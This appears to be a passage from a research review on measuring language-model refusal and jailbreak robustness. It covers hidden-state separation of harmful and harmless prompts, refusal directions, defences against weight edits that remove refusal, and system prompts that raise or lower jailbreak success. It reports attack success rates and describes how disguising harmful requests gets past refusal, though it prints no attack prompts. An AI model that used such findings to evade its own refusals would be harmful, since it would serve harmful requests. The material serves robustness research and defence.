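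Measuring two models at the same layer number does not ensure that the results are comparable. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that refusal is settled at an earlier layer in Llama than in OLMo. One statistic in the paper is 0.82 at the layer where each model's response is settled, but at layer 12 it is 0.28 for Llama and 0.54 for OLMo.

Normalisation can create or remove separation between classes. Suppose the representations of harmful and harmless prompts all point in the same direction, but the harmful ones have lengths near 20 and the harmless ones near 10. The classes are well separated in the residual stream, but RMSNorm divides each vector by its length, so the classes coincide after normalisation. Distances measured after the final normalisation can also depend on arbitrary coordinates, as explained earlier.

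How clearly a model separates harmful from harmless prompts depends on which harmless prompts are used. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) reports that, at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B, a set of harmful requests was clearly separate from ordinary chat prompts but overlapped substantially with harmless prompts whose wording was close to the safety boundary. Only the harmless prompts differed between the two comparisons.

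When a language model appears to separate harmful from harmless prompts, some or all of that separation may come from differences in the kind of work the prompts ask for. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) used the silhouette score, which has almost the same form as RDI but applies to single points. It subtracts the distance within a point's own cluster from the distance to the nearest other cluster, then divides by the larger of the two distances. The score peaked at 0.454 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.551 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.445 in Gemma-3-4B when the clusters were tasks, such as translation. It was far lower in all three models when the clusters were refused and answered prompts within a task.

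### Separation without refusal

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, rewrote each harmful request as a harmless one with similar wording to reduce differences in topic. They then trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when they were stated plainly. When the researchers disguised both kinds of request with jailbreak methods, its accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, to around 80%.

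The disguised harmful prompts included some that had already succeeded against the model. In most cases, then, the hidden state still contained enough information to identify the request as harmful, but the model answered anyway. However, the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples of disguised prompts.

In the original model, the hidden states of harmful and harmless responses also became harder to tell apart once a harmful answer had got past its opening words. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to keep them apart, and the success rates of six attacks fell from between 17% and 95% to at most 8%. Removing either of two main parts of the training objective reduced separation and made attacks more successful. This suggests that separation during the response contributes to robustness, but the same training also taught the model to give safer answers, so the effects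 are hard to disentangle. All three attacks in that comparison had a 0% success rate against one further variant, but only because it produced nonsense.

A model's hidden states can clearly separate harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model fails to refuse the harmful ones, because the direction that distinguishes harmful requests may differ from the one that triggers refusal. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, one for how harmful the request is and one that makes the model refuse when it exceeds 1.5. Harmless requests are at $(0,0)$ and plain harmful ones at $(3,3)$. If a disguise moves a harmful request to $(3,0)$, it is still 3 units from the harmless requests, so a classifier can identify it without error, but the model answers it because the second coordinate is below 1.5.

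Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, looked for two such directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. In early layers, the recognition and refusal directions were nearly opposite, with a cosine of about −0.9. In deep layers, the cosine approached the value expected for unrelated directions. The researchers then strengthened the recognition signal while the models read 100 ambiguous prompts:

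| Model | Prompts interpreted as harmful | Share of those refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

Llama usually answered with a warning instead of refusing. Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition can change without triggering refusal, but these figures support that conclusion much better for Llama than for the other two models. The same separation along the recognition direction would therefore be a poor predictor of refusal in Llama but perhaps a good one in Qwen.

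Other comparisons also found differences between model families. According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, whereas in OLMo it depends on a narrow signal of harm. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* compared the direction for refusing harmful requests with the direction for wrongly refusing harmless ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.90 in Gemma and 0.67 in Llama.

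The label "refused" also covers several classes. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) examined 11 kinds of refusal, including those based on safety and those based on a model's lack of ability, and found a distinct direction for each. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) studied unanswerable questions. The direction that marked a question as unanswerable had an average cosine similarity of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction, which may help explain why models often answer such questions anyway.

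Less separation between harmful and harmless activations can even make a model more robust. Brugere and colleagues defend open-weight models against attackers who edit the weights to remove refusal. These attackers rely on the direction that separates the two classes, so the defence trains the classes to overlap along that direction while preserving the model's refusals and ordinary answers. It had the best average score of seven defences across eight models. The score covered coherence and over-refusal as well as harm, so the defence did not rank first by making the models incoherent or too quick to refuse.

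Zhang and colleagues increased separation to resist attacks through prompts, whereas Brugere and colleagues reduced it to resist attacks on weights. The two groups measured separation in different ways and at different points, so their results do not conflict. But whether a higher score on a robustness metric based on separation is better would depend on the threat, which would have to be stated.

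### One model, many scores

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* that harmless context can greatly change a language model's measured robustness. They tested seven models with three kinds of jailbreak. For each model, they prepared the attack prompts with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). They then reused those attack prompts unchanged, varying only the system prompt, which described one of five personality traits.

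Under one of the attacks, two sizes of Llama 2 had these success rates on 50 harmful requests:

| System prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 14% |
| Openness | 14% | 38% |
| Conscientiousness | 58% | 14% |
| Extraversion | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeableness | 10% | 6% |
| Neuroticism | 44% | 22% |

The smaller model was more robust in three conditions and the larger model in the other three. Some gaps are only one or two requests, but the change from 2% to 58% is far too large to be noise. Context could also help, as under another attack, where Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 54% with no system prompt to 2% with one of the personality prompts.

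In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one of the five prompts gave a higher success rate than no prompt. Chance alone would produce a count of about 17.5, because if all six conditions were equally vulnerable, one of the five prompts would have the highest rate in five cases out of six. The size of the shifts, rather than this count, supports the paper's conclusion.

Park and colleagues then looked at hidden states in Llama-2-13B under the same attack. Using 300 attacked prompts, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the last token's hidden state whether the attack would succeed. Its area under the ROC curve was at least 0.97. For each of the six conditions, they calculated the prompts' average position along the direction the classifier had learned. This average had a correlation of 0.94 with attack success.

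The researchers chose the axis to separate successes from failures in those same conditions, which partly guarantees a high correlation. A better test used 15 role prompts shared online, such as instructions to act as a translator or a mathematics teacher. These prompts changed the success rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points from a baseline of 14%. The correlation between position on the original axis and attack success was 0.61, so position explained about 37% of the variation.

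Hidden states therefore contain some information about how context affects robustness, at least in this model under this attack. But fitting the axis required attack results, so it is not a geometric proxy. A proxy calculated without a system prompt would give Llama-2-13B one score, although the model's vulnerability depends heavily on which system prompt it is given.

Park and colleagues suggest reporting stability alongside the attack success rate. They define it as 1 minus twice the standard deviation of the success rate across conditions. With no system prompt, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar success rates, 88% and 90%, but their stability was 0.881 and 0.621. A model that is consistently vulnerable also has high stability. Vicuna-7B had the highest value, 0.977, because the attack worked at least 94% of the time in every condition.

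### Predicting susceptibility from outputs

The main alternative avoids activations altogether. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare models by what they write. They send the same prompts to every model, and a separate text-embedding model converts each response into a vector. If $\mu_i$ is the table of average response vectors for model $i$, with one row for each of $m$ prompts, the distance between two models is

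$$D_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|_F,$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A standard method then places the models in an eight-dimensional space that approximately preserves these distances. Helm and colleagues predict a new model's susceptibility from the known attack results of models at nearby positions.

This approach needs no shared feature space, layer or token position, because one embedding model encodes all the responses. It uses only outputs, so it works on models whose weights are secret and meets the validity requirement described earlier.

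The researchers tested it on 79 models, using 2,622 prompts to measure each model's true attack success rate. In each of 200 random splits, they used 50 models as references and predicted the other 29. One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of models, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.25. Their method combined the prediction from nearby models with a direct count of successful attacks on the new model. It scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50 prompts, about 98% fewer prompts than a full evaluation uses.

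Much of the higher figure comes from the direct count. With 50 prompts, the count had an average weight of 84% in the combination, and adding the nearby models reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points. With five prompts, adding them reduced the error by 5.2 points. Similarity to other models therefore helps most when there are too few attack results for a reliable count.

Positions based on models' responses to harmless prompts predicted attack success about as well as positions based on a typical category of harmful prompt. A model's general style of responding therefore helps predict its susceptibility, though the link may partly reflect which company trained the model.

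The method accounts for context by treating each system prompt as a separate system. Helm and colleagues gave one small model, Gemma-3-4B, 100 different system prompts, and the success rate of attacks on it ranged from 22% to 80%. Identifying the most susceptible quarter of these systems was harder than it had been across models, with scores of 0.62 for five prompts and 0.86 for 50.

The approach still requires running the attacks on the reference models. Fifty references at 2,622 prompts each require about 131,000 responses. The attacks were fixed prompts, taken from the last turn of longer conversations, so the predictions cover susceptibility to those prompts, not to an attacker who adapts to the model. In the main results, a response counted as a successful attack if it had at least ten characters and contained none of 30 refusal phrases, so irrelevant answers would count as successes.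 Using a language model to judge the responses gave lower success rates, but the rates from the two methods had a correlation of 0.86 across models.

The reference models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since replaced. Reference models are informative about a new model only if it resembles some of them, and the random splits did not test models from a later generation.
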